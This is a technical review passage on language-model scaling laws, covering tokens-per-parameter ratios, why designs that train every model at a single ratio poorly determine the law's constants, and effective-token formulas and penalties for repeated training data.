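Counting embeddings as parameters lowers the ratio of tokens to parameters, and it can also change how the best ratio varies with compute. In *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) left embeddings out of their main fit, although embeddings make up 55% of the parameters in their smallest model. The fit gave α = 0.112 and β = 0.126, so the best ratio falls slowly with compute. Including embeddings raises α to 0.24, and including only the output layer raises it to 0.18. Both alternatives fit the losses about as well as the main fit, and a change in α that large could make the best ratio rise with compute instead.

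In mixture-of-experts models, the ratios for active and total parameters differ by more than the competing estimates of the optimum do. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which is 22 per total parameter and 400 per active parameter. The first ratio is typical of a Chinchilla-style model and the second of a heavily overtrained one. Active parameters determine the compute per token, but the inactive ones also store what the model has learned, so neither ratio is directly comparable with that of a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token.

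Architecture and context length also affect the compute-optimal ratio, because they change how much compute each parameter requires. In a transformer, relating each token to earlier ones takes a growing share of the compute as the context gets longer. Beck and colleagues found that the best transformer for a given compute budget gets smaller as the context lengthens. The best size barely changed for the xLSTM, a recurrent design whose compute grows only in proportion to context length. At equal compute, the best xLSTM was also larger than the best transformer but used a similar number of tokens, so its best ratio of tokens to parameters was lower.

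### What developers do

Huang and colleagues collected 257 base models (models before any fine-tuning) whose developers had published both the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. The median dense model below 1 billion parameters trained on about 6,800 tokens per parameter. The median was 1,040 for dense models with 1 to 10 billion parameters and 210 for those with 10 to 100 billion. Mixture-of-experts models had a median of 1,640 per active parameter. All these figures count repeated tokens.

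A table by Epoch AI, whose newest entries date from July 2025, gives figures for individual models:

| Model | Released | Training tokens | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (70 billion parameters) | 2022 | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 20 |
| BLOOM (176 billion) | 2022 | 0.38 trillion | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 2023 | 2 trillion | 286 | 286 |
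| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 2023 | 2 trillion | 29 | 29 |
| Llama 3 (70 billion) | 2024 | 15 trillion | 214 | 214 |
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion) | 2024 | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5 (72 billion) | 2024 | 18 trillion | 248 | 248 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion) | 2024 | 14.8 trillion | 22 | 400 |
| Kimi K2 (1 trillion) | 2025 | 15.5 trillion | 15.5 | 484 |
| EXAONE 4.0 (32 billion) | 2025 | 14 trillion | 438 | 438 |

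BLOOM, an open multilingual model, still followed the older pattern of training a very large model on little text. Llama 3.1 is close to the optimum of 41 tokens per parameter that Meta had estimated for its compute budget. Most of the others have ratios well above Chinchilla's, counting only active parameters.

Developers often train every model in a family on the same text, so the smaller models have higher ratios. Both Llama 2 models in the table trained on 2 trillion tokens, which gives the smaller one ten times as many tokens per parameter. This helps explain why the survey's medians fall as models get larger. A typical model of 3 billion parameters at 1,040 TPP uses about 3 trillion tokens, and one of 30 billion at 210 TPP uses about 6 trillion, so the amount of text only doubles while the model grows tenfold. The higher ratios would also take an impractical amount of text for the largest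 models. At 1,040 TPP, the 405-billion-parameter Llama model would have needed 421 trillion tokens, 27 times what it used.

These ratios do not always show how much distinct text a model was trained on. Epoch AI had to assume that the developers of Qwen-72B, an earlier model trained on 3 trillion tokens, did not repeat any data. Huang and colleagues point out that a model at the median of 1,040 TPP would still have 260 unique tokens per parameter if it had been trained for four epochs.

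### Why a smaller model can be worth the extra training

The compute-optimal ratio minimises training compute alone. Once deployed, a model uses about 2N operations for every token it processes or generates, so a smaller model saves compute for as long as people use it. Beck and colleagues credit this argument for overtraining to Sardana and colleagues (2024).

With the C4 constants, training at 234 TPP instead of 20 reaches the same loss with 62% fewer parameters but 69% more training compute. A model with 27 billion parameters could therefore replace one with 70 billion, and would use about 87 billion fewer operations per token at inference. These savings would offset the extra training compute after about 4.7 trillion tokens, a little over three times as many as the larger model was trained on.

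The best ratio for a given amount of use follows from the same law. If the model processes T tokens in service, its total compute is

6ND + 2NT

Minimising this for a fixed loss, with α = β, gives

D/N = (B/A)^(1/α) × (1 + T/(3D))^(1/α)

The first factor is the usual compute-optimal ratio, which is about 20 for C4. The second grows quickly with use. The best ratio is about 44 if the model processes as many tokens in use as in training, about 140 if it processes three times as many, and about 1,250 if it processes ten times as many.

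The formula can also be used to estimate how much use would justify the ratios in the survey. A median of 210 TPP makes sense if a model processes about 4 times as many tokens in service as in training. The multiple is about 9 for 1,040 TPP and about 21 for 6,800. These estimates are rough because the constants come from one corpus and from runs with much lower ratios. They also assume that chips run as efficiently in service as in training. Generating text one token at a time is often less efficient, which strengthens the case for a small model. Many small models must also fit into the memory of a phone or laptop, which fixes their size regardless of the formula.

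Overtraining makes sense only if the loss keeps falling at high ratios. Beck and colleagues trained transformers and xLSTMs at ratios from 22 to 2,200 TPP, well beyond the 640 that Gadre and colleagues had reached. The lines for different ratios stayed parallel for both architectures, so larger models continued to improve at the usual rate even when heavily overtrained.

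## Why runs at a single ratio cannot pin down a scaling law

Runs of smaller models at 20 tokens per parameter (TPP) can predict the loss of a larger model at 20 TPP. Some researchers also fit the full three-term law to runs at one ratio, or at a few similar ones, and use it to estimate the best ratio or the loss at a ratio they never tried. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, argue that such estimates are unreliable. At a fixed ratio, parameters and tokens always rise together, so the fit cannot separate their effects, a problem statisticians call collinearity. Running every model at 20 TPP is therefore a poor way to measure how much parameters and tokens each contribute, even though 20 may be a good ratio for training one model.

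### Two terms that merge into one

If every run has the same ratio k, then D = kN, and the three-term law becomes

L = E + A/N^α + B/(kN)^β

When α = β, the last two terms fall at the same rate as N grows, and they add up to one:

L = E + (A + B·k^(−α))/N^α

The runs can then determine E, α and the sum A + B·k^(−α), but not A or B separately. Any values of A and B that give the same sum fit equally well, however many models the researcher trains.

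With the C4 constants from earlier sections (E = 1.87, A = 521, B = 1,488 and both exponents 0.353), the sum at 20 TPP is 1,038. Here are those constants with two other pairs that have the same sum:

| A | B | Sum at 20 TPP | Sum at 200 TPP | Loss at 20 TPP, 1 billion parameters | Loss at 200 TPP, 1 billion parameters | Best TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 521 | 1,488 | 1,038 | 750 | 2.56 | 2.37 | 20 |
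| 800 | 685 | 1,038 | 906 | 2.56 | 2.47 | 0.6 |
| 200 | 2,412 | 1,038 | 572 | 2.56 | 2.25 | 1,160 |

At 20 TPP, all three pairs predict the same loss for every model size. At 200 TPP, their predictions differ by up to 0.22 nats, which is more than the 0.19 nats that ten times the data would take off the model's loss under the C4 constants. The best ratios implied by the three pairs differ by a factor of about 1,800, so a ladder of runs at 20 TPP cannot show that 20 is a good ratio.

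Kricheli and colleagues recommend fitting the merged form to runs at a single ratio, since it replaces A and B with one coefficient and needs only three model sizes. Keeping both coefficients can worsen predictions even at the ratio used for the fit. DataDecide is a public suite of models trained on 25 data recipes, all at 100 TPP. When its developers predicted results for their 1-billion-parameter models, the relative error was 6.5% with a law in compute alone and 231% with a five-constant law in N and D.

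### Nearly equal exponents

If the exponents differ a little, the two terms fall at slightly different rates, so a fit can in principle separate them. With Hoffmann and colleagues' rounded exponents, 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data, the data term grows relative to the size term as N^0.06. Their ratio therefore changes by only 32% over a hundredfold range of model sizes. The only evidence of how the loss divides between them is a slight bend in the curve, and small measurement errors can hide that bend or produce a false one.

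Kricheli and colleagues measure the problem with a condition number, which is the variance of the worst-estimated combination of A and B divided by that of the best-estimated one. At a single ratio, it grows as 1/(α − β)². Halving the gap between the exponents halves the bend, which doubles the uncertainty about the split and so quadruples the variance.

With a gap of 0.06 between the exponents and the 14 model sizes in their experiments, the condition number is between 1,000 and 10,000, so the split between A and B is roughly 30 to 100 times as uncertain as the best-determined combination of the two. In Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected Chinchilla fit, the gap is only 0.018, which would make the condition number about 11 times larger. If Liu and Gore are right that both exponents are one third, runs at one ratio cannot separate A from B at all.

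These figures treat E, α and β as known. When the fit also estimates them, the confidence interval for A becomes about 10,000 times as wide as the one for the merged coefficient. Repeating every run shrinks all the uncertainties by the same factor, so the condition number stays the same. Changing the error measure that the fit minimises does not help much either, because the problem comes from the choice of runs.

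### How far apart the ratios must be

Runs at a second ratio can separate A from B if it is far enough from the first. Kricheli and colleagues derive a threshold that a researcher can check before training anything:

variance of k^(−β) ≥ (1 + mean of k^(−2β))² / κ

The variance and mean are over the ratios in the design, and κ is the largest acceptable condition number. The paper sets κ to 100, so the worst-determined combination is at most about ten times as uncertain as the best-determined one. With a single ratio, the variance is zero, so the design always fails.

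If the lower ratio is 20 TPP, the upper one must be at least 270 to 390, depending on β. If the lower ratio is 5 TPP, an upper ratio of about 32 is enough, but this difference comes from the choice of units. Measuring D in thousands of tokens instead of tokens changes the condition number, although the runs contain the same information. For a given spread of ratios, A is equally uncertain wherever the range starts.

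The threshold is also approximate, because it assumes the exponents are equal. Ratios of 20 and 100 fail it, but an exact calculation with those ratios for ten of the model sizes in the experiments gives a condition number of 80, which is acceptable. Kricheli and colleagues therefore use the threshold as a quick screen and base the decision on the exact calculation.

Their recipe is to train half the runs at each of two distant ratios, such as 20 and 400 tokens per parameter, with the same widely spaced model sizes at both. Adding ratios in between helps check whether the law has the right shape but, for the same number of runs, usually makes the split less certain.

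Even runs at many different ratios cannot separate the two terms if D^β is the same multiple of N^α in every run, because the terms then stay exactly proportional. This happens along the compute-optimal path, where α × A/N^α always equals β × B/D^β. So if each model in a ladder trains at the best ratio for its own compute budget, the runs cannot separate A from B, even if that ratio changes with scale. Hoffmann and colleagues avoided this problem by training models of several sizes at each compute budget, which gave them a wide range of ratios.

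### The experiment

To test the theory, Kricheli and colleagues trained about 1,900 models with 5 to 77 million parameters, embeddings included, on five collections of English text: C4, RedPajama, Wikipedia, academic papers and synthetic educational text. They compared two designs with similar numbers of runs. The narrow design used 12 ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. The varied design combined ten model sizes with 12 amounts of data, from about 10 to 276 million tokens, so its ratios ranged from about 0.2 to 55.

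They fitted four laws to each design: the three-term law, Kaplan and colleagues' older law, Muennighoff and colleagues' law for repeated data, and one from speech recognition. They then predicted held-out runs with larger models, more data or higher ratios. Laws fitted to the varied design predicted better in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons, and their typical error was a third lower (0.156 against 0.237). Laws fitted to the narrow design matched their own runs more closely (R² = 0.985 against 0.953), so a closer fit did not mean better predictions.

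The 1,500 comparisons come from 50 combinations of text, law and epoch, each fitted from 30 random starting points to the same trained models, so they are not independent. The varied design had the lower average error in 49 of the 50 combinations. Some combinations use the training loss from a second or third epoch, which is a poor measure once text repeats, but in the first epoch alone the varied design had the lower error in 99.8% of comparisons.

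The advantage was largest where the theory predicts it. The varied design won 98.7% of comparisons on held-out runs away from the narrow design's ratios, and 72% on runs along or just beyond those ratios, where the two designs were about equal on Wikipedia and RedPajama.

The choice of design also changed the implied best way to allocate compute. In one pair of three-term fits for the final epoch on Wikipedia, the best model size grew as C^0.36 with the narrow design and as C^0.68 with the varied one. The varied fit also put E at zero, which is implausible, so neither exponent is very reliable.

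Even the narrow design in the main comparison had 12 ratios, so that comparison does not test a single ratio. Kricheli and colleagues also compared thousands of smaller subsets, with the same number of runs from each design. For the three-term law, the varied subsets won 69% of the time on average, but only about half the time on academic and synthetic text. They calculated that poor conditioning does not explain most of these wins when the narrow subset has two or more ratios.

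Results from other researchers' models are weaker still. Kricheli and colleagues reanalysed 984 fully trained runs from five public releases, including the Chinchilla and Farseer runs. Varied subsets predicted better than equally large narrow ones in only 47% of pairs. The narrow subsets did get worse as their coverage fell further behind, with their relative error rising by 40% for every tenfold difference in how well the two subsets met the threshold. Adding five more releases with losses from partway through training reduced that estimate to 4%, which is indistinguishable from zero.

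For groups of models centred above 1 billion parameters, the estimate from the five original releases was 28%, with an interval from −9% to 41%. The algebra for a single ratio holds at any model size, but it is still unknown how much a narrow range of ratios harms predictions for large models. Kricheli and colleagues also used only one basic architecture and one training recipe in their own experiments.

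### Published designs

Kricheli and colleagues also screened 206 papers and found 24 that fitted a law in both N and D and gave enough detail to recover their ratios. Eleven of these pass the threshold and 13 fail.

One failure is *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026), which compares optimisers with runs at four ratios. Others are the studies behind two families of open models, MiniCPM and OLMo. The table gives each design's approximate condition number, with parameters counted as in the original paper:

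| Design | Tokens per parameter | Condition number | Result at a limit of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 0.09 to 42,600 | 17 | pass |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.04 to 341 | 18 | pass |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.03 to 56,000 | 48 | pass |
| Gadre and colleagues, five-run fit | 20 and 320 | 94 | pass |
| OLMo ladder | 20, 40, 100 and 200 | 210 | fail |
| MiniCPM | 10 to 60 | 330 | fail |
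| *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* | 30, 50, 100 and 200 | 380 | fail |
| DataDecide | 100 | infinite | fail |

Three of the 13 failures have only one ratio. Nine of the other ten have condition numbers between 120 and 380, which exceed the limit by less than a factor of four. At 380, the worst-determined combination is about 19 times as uncertain as the best, compared with 10 times at the limit. This makes the split between parameters and data less certain but does not make the fit useless.

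Whether a failure matters depends on what the researchers wanted to know. The MiniCPM team concluded that a model should train on 192 tokens per parameter, although none of the runs behind the fit went above 60. This estimate depends directly on the uncertain split. The OLMo team used its ladder to predict the task loss of two much larger models, trained at 385 and 571 tokens per parameter. Those ratios were also outside the ladder's range, but the predictions were off by only 5 to 7%.

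The test's results are uncertain for designs near the limit. The proof covers only the six of the 24 designs that train every model size at every ratio, and all six fail. For the other 18, the test is a rule of thumb that gives every ratio equal weight. If each ratio is weighted by the number of runs that used it, two designs that passed now fail. One is Gadre and colleagues' five-run fit, which had only one run at 320 TPP but still predicted much larger runs well.

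A pass does not guarantee correct constants either. Hoffmann and colleagues' design passes easily, but their published constants still needed Besiroglu and colleagues' correction.

### What a wider spread leaves uncertain

A wide spread of ratios separates A from B, but the other constants can still compensate for one another. Videau and colleagues find E especially hard to estimate, because the other constants easily offset an error in it. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* reports a similar problem within each term. When the fitted α rises, A rises with it, so A/N^α barely changes over the tested sizes. The paper therefore warns against judging optimisers by their fitted exponents, because small changes in the data can shift them a lot.

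These trade-offs can affect forecasts even at a familiar ratio. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) applied the standard fitting procedure to four published sets of runs, including those for Chinchilla and Llama 3, and searched for other constants that fitted at least as well. They then extrapolated the fits to 300 times the compute of the largest run, at 20 tokens per parameter. Depending on the set, the most pessimistic fit predicted that reaching the same loss would take 14 to 146 times as much compute as the most optimistic fit predicted.

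Part of that range arose because the standard procedure stopped before reaching the best fit, but better optimisation does not remove it entirely. On an artificial set of runs, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two fits that were both within 1% of the lowest fitting error but differed 75-fold in the compute they implied. They recommend reporting the range of forecasts from all nearly optimal fits instead of a single curve, and provide an algorithm that computes this range.

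*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) proposes a simpler way to make the fitting more stable. For any given α and β, the law is linear in E, A and B, so a computer can solve for those three directly and search only over the exponents. This avoids much of the numerical trouble but cannot make up for ratios the researcher never tried. Laws for repeated data use the same constants, so any errors in the constants affect those laws too.

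## Effective tokens: the exponential-decay formula

Applying the three-term law to a run with repeated data requires a single value for D. Muennighoff and colleagues proposed using effective tokens in 2023 and kept this approach in the 2025 journal version of their paper. They replaced D with effective tokens and N with a matching quantity for models that are too large for their data, but left the law's constants at the values they had fitted to C4. Their experiments also gave rise to the common rule of thumb that four epochs are almost as good as fresh text.

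### Summing the value of the repeats

Suppose that each repeat of the data is worth a fixed fraction, 1 − δ, of the pass before it. With δ = 0.25, the first pass over the U unique tokens counts in full, the second counts as 0.75U and the third as 0.56U. After R epochs the total is

effective tokens = U[1 + (1 − δ) + (1 − δ)² + … + (1 − δ)^(R−1)]

This is a geometric series, and it sums to

effective tokens = U[1 + ((1 − δ)/δ) × (1 − (1 − δ)^(R−1))]

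The last factor stays below 1 however long the run lasts, so the repeats together can never add more than (1 − δ)/δ times U. This limit is the saturation constant, R*. When δ is small, 1 − δ is close to e^(−1/R*), and substituting that gives the formula that Muennighoff and colleagues use:

effective tokens = U[1 + R*(1 − e^(−(R−1)/R*))]

With one epoch, the exponential equals 1 and effective tokens equal U. When the number of repeats is far below R*, effective tokens are almost R × U, so repeated tokens count nearly as much as fresh ones. With unlimited repeats, effective tokens level off at U(1 + R*).

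The exponential formula closely approximates the exact series. With δ = 0.25, five epochs count as 3.05 by the exact series and 3.21 by the exponential formula. The fitted δ is much smaller, and with it the two differ by about 2% at four epochs.

Exponential decay is a convenient assumption, and other curves that level off describe the data about as well. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, compared an exponential, a hyperbola and a hyperbolic tangent on 108 runs with repeated data. The curves' prediction errors in the logarithm of the loss were 0.020, 0.021 and 0.019 respectively, which are too close to show which curve is best.

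### Four epochs, sixteen epochs and the ceiling

Muennighoff and colleagues estimated R* from 182 runs with 7 million to 9 billion parameters and 1 to 500 epochs. The result was 15.4, which they usually round to 15. The table applies the rounded value to a model with 1 billion parameters and 5 billion unique tokens:

| Epochs | TPP | Epochs of fresh text with the same value | Effective TPP | Average value of a repeated token (η) | Value of the next repeated token |
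|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.0 | 5.0 | – | 100% |
| 2 | 10 | 2.0 | 9.8 | 97% | 94% |
| 4 | 20 | 3.7 | 18.6 | 91% | 82% |
| 8 | 40 | 6.6 | 33 | 80% | 63% |
| 16 | 80 | 10.5 | 52 | 63% | 37% |
| 32 | 160 | 14.1 | 71 | 42% | 13% |
| 64 | 320 | 15.8 | 79 | 23% | 1.5% |
| unlimited | unlimited | 16 | 80 | 0% | 0% |

Four epochs on 5 billion tokens count as 18.6 billion fresh ones, so the run's effective TPP is 18.6 at a nominal 20. Whether a researcher sorts the run by nominal or effective TPP hardly matters here. It matters a lot after 16 epochs, when the nominal TPP is 80 and the effective TPP is 52. Training for 64 epochs quadruples the nominal TPP to 320 but raises the effective TPP only to 79. More epochs could not raise it past 80.

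### What R* measures

Muennighoff and colleagues describe R* as roughly the "half-life" of repeated data. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the half-life of data reuse and also as the number of epochs after which more training brings much smaller returns. These descriptions can easily mislead readers into thinking that, under the formula, repeated text is worth half as much as fresh text after 15 repeats, or nothing from then on.

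After 15 repeats (16 epochs), the repeated tokens are worth on average 63% as much as fresh ones (1 − 1/e). Tokens in the next repeat are worth only 37% as much (1/e). The average is higher because it includes the early repeats, whose tokens were worth nearly as much as fresh ones.

The value of one more repeat falls to half that of fresh text after about 10 repeats. The average value of all repeats so far falls to half after about 24, so the half-value epoch count is about 25. Either point could be called the "half-life", and R* lies between them.

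The average value of a repeated token describes what a finished run got out of its repeated data, but a developer deciding whether to continue needs the value of the next token. At 40 epochs, the repeats have averaged 36% of the value of fresh text, but another pass is worth only 7% of a pass over fresh text and takes just as much compute. Muennighoff and colleagues label 40 epochs in their main chart as the point where repeating is worthless, which is a fair description of the next pass but not of the 39 repeats already done.

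R* is exactly the most that repeats can ever add, as a multiple of the unique tokens. Qin and colleagues call it the saturation ceiling. The same constant sets how fast the value of repeats falls, so under this formula a data set with a high ceiling must also lose value slowly.

### Parameters in excess

The three-term law has a second problem when data are scarce. It predicts that growing a model from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters lowers the loss by the same amount whether the training set contains a billion tokens or just one. Muennighoff and colleagues point out that the extra 9 billion parameters could not help the model learn anything more from a single token. They therefore let the value of parameters decay too.

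They begin with the model size that would be compute-optimal for a single pass over the unique tokens. With the C4 constants it is

base parameters = 0.051 × U

or one parameter for about every 20 unique tokens. If the model is no larger than this, all its parameters count in full. If it is larger, the excess decays in the same way as repeated data:

effective parameters = base × [1 + R*_N(1 − e^(−(N/base − 1)/R*_N))]

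The fit gave R*_N = 5.3, so no model can count as more than 6.3 times the base size. For 5 billion unique tokens, the base is 255 million parameters. A model with 1 billion parameters counts as 828 million, and one with 10 billion counts as only 1.6 billion. The predicted loss comes from putting both effective quantities into the three-term law:

L = E + A/(effective parameters)^α + B/(effective tokens)^β

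Since the base depends on U, the same model has fewer effective parameters when the data set is smaller. A run that repeats data therefore has both fewer effective tokens and fewer effective parameters than a run of the same length on fresh text. For the model with 1 billion parameters, the law predicts a loss of 2.56 after one pass over 20 billion fresh tokens and 2.60 after four passes over 5 billion. The token formula accounts for only about a quarter of that gap.

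For a model that is large relative to its data, the token formula alone overestimates effective tokens, meaning the number of fresh tokens that would give the same loss. Under the full law, the four-epoch run matches one pass over about 15.5 billion fresh tokens, compared with 18.6 billion under the token formula. The 16-epoch run matches about 40 billion, compared with 52 billion.

With at least 20 unique tokens per parameter, as in many overtrained models, the correction disappears and the token formula is enough.

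The parameter formula has less support than the token formula. Muennighoff and colleagues adopted it by symmetry and for mathematical convenience, and Lovelace and colleagues see no clear reason why parameters should follow the same curve as repeated data. It also disagrees with one of the original experiments, in which models of several sizes trained for a single epoch on 100 million tokens. All the models were far larger than the base size of about 5 million parameters, so the formula predicts practically the same loss for each, but those with more than 2 billion parameters did clearly worse than those with 200 million to 1 billion. Muennighoff and colleagues suspected that better regularisation would remove the difference but did not test this.

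### The experiments behind the four-epoch rule

Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with up to 8.7 billion parameters, 900 billion training tokens and 1,500 epochs. In one group of runs, they held the data set fixed and varied the model size and the number of epochs. The four-epoch rule comes from another group, in which they held compute fixed and varied only the amount of distinct text.

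The experiments used three model sizes, each with the number of training tokens that would be compute-optimal in a single pass: 55 billion for 2.8 billion parameters, 84 billion for 4.2 billion, and 178 billion for 8.7 billion. Eight runs at each size reached that total in 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 14 and 44 epochs. For example, the largest model trained on 178 billion tokens once in one run, 44 billion tokens four times in another, and 4 billion tokens 44 times in a third.

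Several choices made the runs easier to compare. The smaller data sets were subsets of the larger ones, so a run with more epochs used no text that was missing from a run with fewer epochs. Every run repeated its whole data set, in a new order each time. Runs with the same model size had the same length and learning-rate schedule. Muennighoff and colleagues measured the final loss on 210 million held-out tokens of C4.

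Loss rose as the amount of distinct text fell, but slowly at first. The largest model's loss was only 0.5% higher after four epochs on 44 billion tokens than after one epoch on 178 billion. The law predicts a gap of about 0.7%, which is roughly the right size.

The 0.5% gap in loss is small, about 0.012 nats, but loss falls so slowly with extra data at this scale that a small gap can correspond to a lot of text. With the C4 constants, loss would rise by the same amount if the model trained on roughly 146 billion fresh tokens instead of 178 billion. By that measure, a repeated token in the four-epoch run was worth about three quarters of a fresh one. This estimate is rough because it rests on a rounded difference between two single runs. Still, it shows that "almost as good as fresh" describes the loss, and that a developer who had enough fresh text would give up the benefit of a lot of it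 by training for four epochs instead.

In the runs trained for 44 epochs, held-out loss fell at first, then rose partway through training, and the law greatly underestimates the final held-out loss. The same runs had the lowest training loss at each model size.

Muennighoff and colleagues repeated all the runs on OSCAR, a noisier web collection, and found the same pattern. Held-out loss sometimes jumped when the largest models began a new epoch. The developers of Galactica, an earlier language model for science, had stopped training after a similar small rise at the start of the fifth epoch. In the new runs, loss soon began falling again, which suggests that Galactica's training was stopped too early.

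All the fixed-compute runs had about 20 training tokens per parameter, so the four-epoch rule describes models with about 5 unique tokens per parameter. The experiment did not test whether the rule also holds for models trained on 200 or 1,000 tokens per parameter.

### Benchmark scores

Muennighoff and colleagues also tested the models on 19 language tasks, including answering science questions, choosing the right ending for a story, and summarising articles. They rescaled the scores so that random guessing gives 0 and a perfect result gives 100. The averages for the models trained on C4 were:

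| Epochs | Unique tokens per parameter (approximate) | 2.8 billion parameters | 4.2 billion parameters | 8.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20.9 | 22.1 | 26.2 |
| 2 | 10 | 20.4 | 22.3 | 26.3 |
| 3 | 7 | 20.4 | 21.9 | 24.3 |
| 4 | 5 | 20.6 | 22.8 | 26.8 |
| 5 | 4 | 19.9 | 22.5 | 26.1 |
| 7 | 3 | 19.7 | 21.6 | 23.5 |
| 14 | 1.4 | 19.2 | 20.6 | 22.4 |
| 44 | 0.5 | 14.1 | 15.2 | 18.3 |

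The scores show no consistent decline up to four epochs. They fall slightly by 14 epochs and collapse at 44, in line with the loss. The figures for the two smaller sizes are averages over five training runs each. The largest model had only one run per setting, so its dips at three and seven epochs mean little. Well over half of each dip comes from CommitmentBank, a task with only 56 questions.

The benchmarks are too noisy to rule out a small harm from repeating data. The average score of the 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on OSCAR fell from 19.4 after one epoch to 18.2 after four, a drop of nearly twice its standard error. About 40% of that drop comes from one erratic task, BoolQ. HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, gives steadier results. The largest model trained on C4 scored 37.8 after one epoch, 37.4 after four, 36.1 after 14 and 27.5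 after 44, a pattern much like that of the loss curve.

### How firmly the runs fix R*

Muennighoff and colleagues fitted several versions of their law to the same 182 runs. The versions describe the runs about equally well once they let repeated data decay, but they put R* at very different values:

| Version | R* | R*_N | R² | Value of 4 epochs | Value of 16 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decay | – | – | 0.14 | 4 | 16 |
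| Only repeated data decay | 2.9 | – | 0.74 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Data and parameters decay, exponential formula | 15 | 5.3 | 0.78 | 3.7 | 10.5 |
| Data and parameters decay, exact series | 95 | 1.7 | 0.81 | 3.9 | 14.8 |

The values of 4 and 16 epochs are measured in epochs of fresh text and calculated from the token formula alone. For the exact series, Muennighoff and colleagues report a δ of 0.0104 for data, which corresponds to an R* of 95.

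The estimates of R* vary because most of the runs with many epochs also had far more parameters than their data could support, so the fit can attribute a high loss to either repeated tokens or excess parameters. Without a parameter formula, the fit attributes all of the effect to the tokens, and R* drops to 2.9. With the exact series, it attributes more of the effect to the parameters, and R* rises to 95. The exact series fits slightly better than the published formula, which Muennighoff and colleagues preferred because it has fewer terms and is easier to interpret.

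Four epochs count as 3.7 to 3.9 epochs of fresh data in both versions that let parameters decay, so the advice about a few epochs does not depend on the exact R*. The maximum gain from repetition does depend on it, and the published limit of 16 times the original data set comes from one of several formulas that fit about equally well.

Prabhudesai and colleagues trained 100 ordinary language models on 25, 50 or 100 million unique tokens from C4, with settings copied from Muennighoff and colleagues, and fitted the same formulas. They found a data constant R* of 31, twice the original, and a parameter constant R*_N of 55, ten times the original. The parameter constant is now the larger one, which matters because the original paper's advice on model size depends on the order of the two. For masked diffusion models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden words instead of predicting the next one,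 R* was about 500.

R* may have no single true value, even for ordinary models. Qin and colleagues found that a constant R* gave prediction errors about 40% larger than an R* that varies with model size and unique tokens per parameter.

The formula is also weak at predicting the level of the loss. Before comparing the law with their fixed-compute runs, Muennighoff and colleagues shifted each predicted curve to match the measured loss after one epoch. The close agreement that followed is evidence for the shape of the curve, which determines the value of repeats. Without the shift, the formula predicts a loss of about 2.23 for the 8.7-billion-parameter model after seven epochs, while the measured loss was 2.376. Some mismatch is not surprising, because the constants came from Hoffmann and colleagues' runs, which used a different training setup.

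### A loss that can only fall

In the formula, each additional epoch adds to the effective tokens, by an amount that shrinks towards zero but stays positive. Effective parameters do not depend on the number of epochs. The predicted loss on the same data therefore falls with every epoch, and the law cannot describe a run in which further repetition raises the loss.

Real runs do sometimes get worse, as the 44-epoch runs did partway through training. Several smaller models trained on 100 million unique tokens also had a higher loss at 200 epochs than at 59. Muennighoff and colleagues knew this and removed most such runs before fitting. A later fit in the same paper included them and used 296 runs instead of 182. The published R* therefore comes from a fit that excludes more than a third of the available runs, those most harmed by repetition or excess size.

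They gave two reasons for leaving harm out of the law. They expected that better regularisation would turn the rise into a plateau, and they argued that a developer can avoid the rise anyway by stopping once the loss levels off. The second reason asks more of the developer than it seems to. The formula never predicts a turning point, so it cannot help in planning a run that ends before one. Stopping in the middle of a longer run is not equivalent to planning a shorter one either, because the learning rate has not yet come down as far as it should. (They also tried a version in which the loss can rise, but it made early repeats look better than they were.)

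Other laws built on this idea have the same limit. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) examines a law for mixing a small, repeated data set into a large supply of general text, with the same exponential term for the repeats. In this law, the effective data always increase with the number of repeats, but the measured loss rises at high repetition. The law needs a separate term that grows with repetition to reproduce that rise.

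Lovelace and colleagues found that omitting the harm from repetition causes systematic errors in the predictions. In their runs on 200 million unique tokens, the law of Muennighoff and colleagues predicted too low a loss at high epoch counts, even with the parameter formula included. The error grew with the number of epochs and with the size of the model relative to its unique tokens. Adding an explicit penalty for repetition improved the fit to both these runs and the original ones from Muennighoff and colleagues, including runs of up to 64 epochs.

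## What repetition costs, and when loss rises

The effective-token formula can give a repeated token less credit than a fresh one, but never negative credit. The alternative is to give every training token full credit and add a penalty for repetition. The predicted loss then falls while the benefit of further training exceeds the added penalty, and rises after that. The penalty also depends on the size of the model relative to its data, which explains why some studies found that larger models tolerate less repetition while others found little difference.

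### An added penalty

Lovelace and colleagues first fitted the three-term law to 60 runs in which each model saw its text once. They used this fit to predict the losses of runs with repeated text as though every token had been fresh, and then measured how far the real losses lay above the predictions. This excess loss was larger for bigger models and for smaller data sets, and each further epoch added more to it than the one before. Their simplest law describes it with one new constant, P:

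L = E + A/N^α + B/(RU)^β + P(R − 1)N/U

N includes embeddings. With a single epoch, the last term is zero, leaving the three-term law. Each repeat adds P nats to the loss if the model has one parameter per unique token, or 2P if the model has two.

This version makes every repeat equally harmful, although the measurements suggested otherwise. A version with four constants lets the penalty grow at a different rate with each quantity:

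penalty = P(R − 1)^δ × (N/U^γ)^κ

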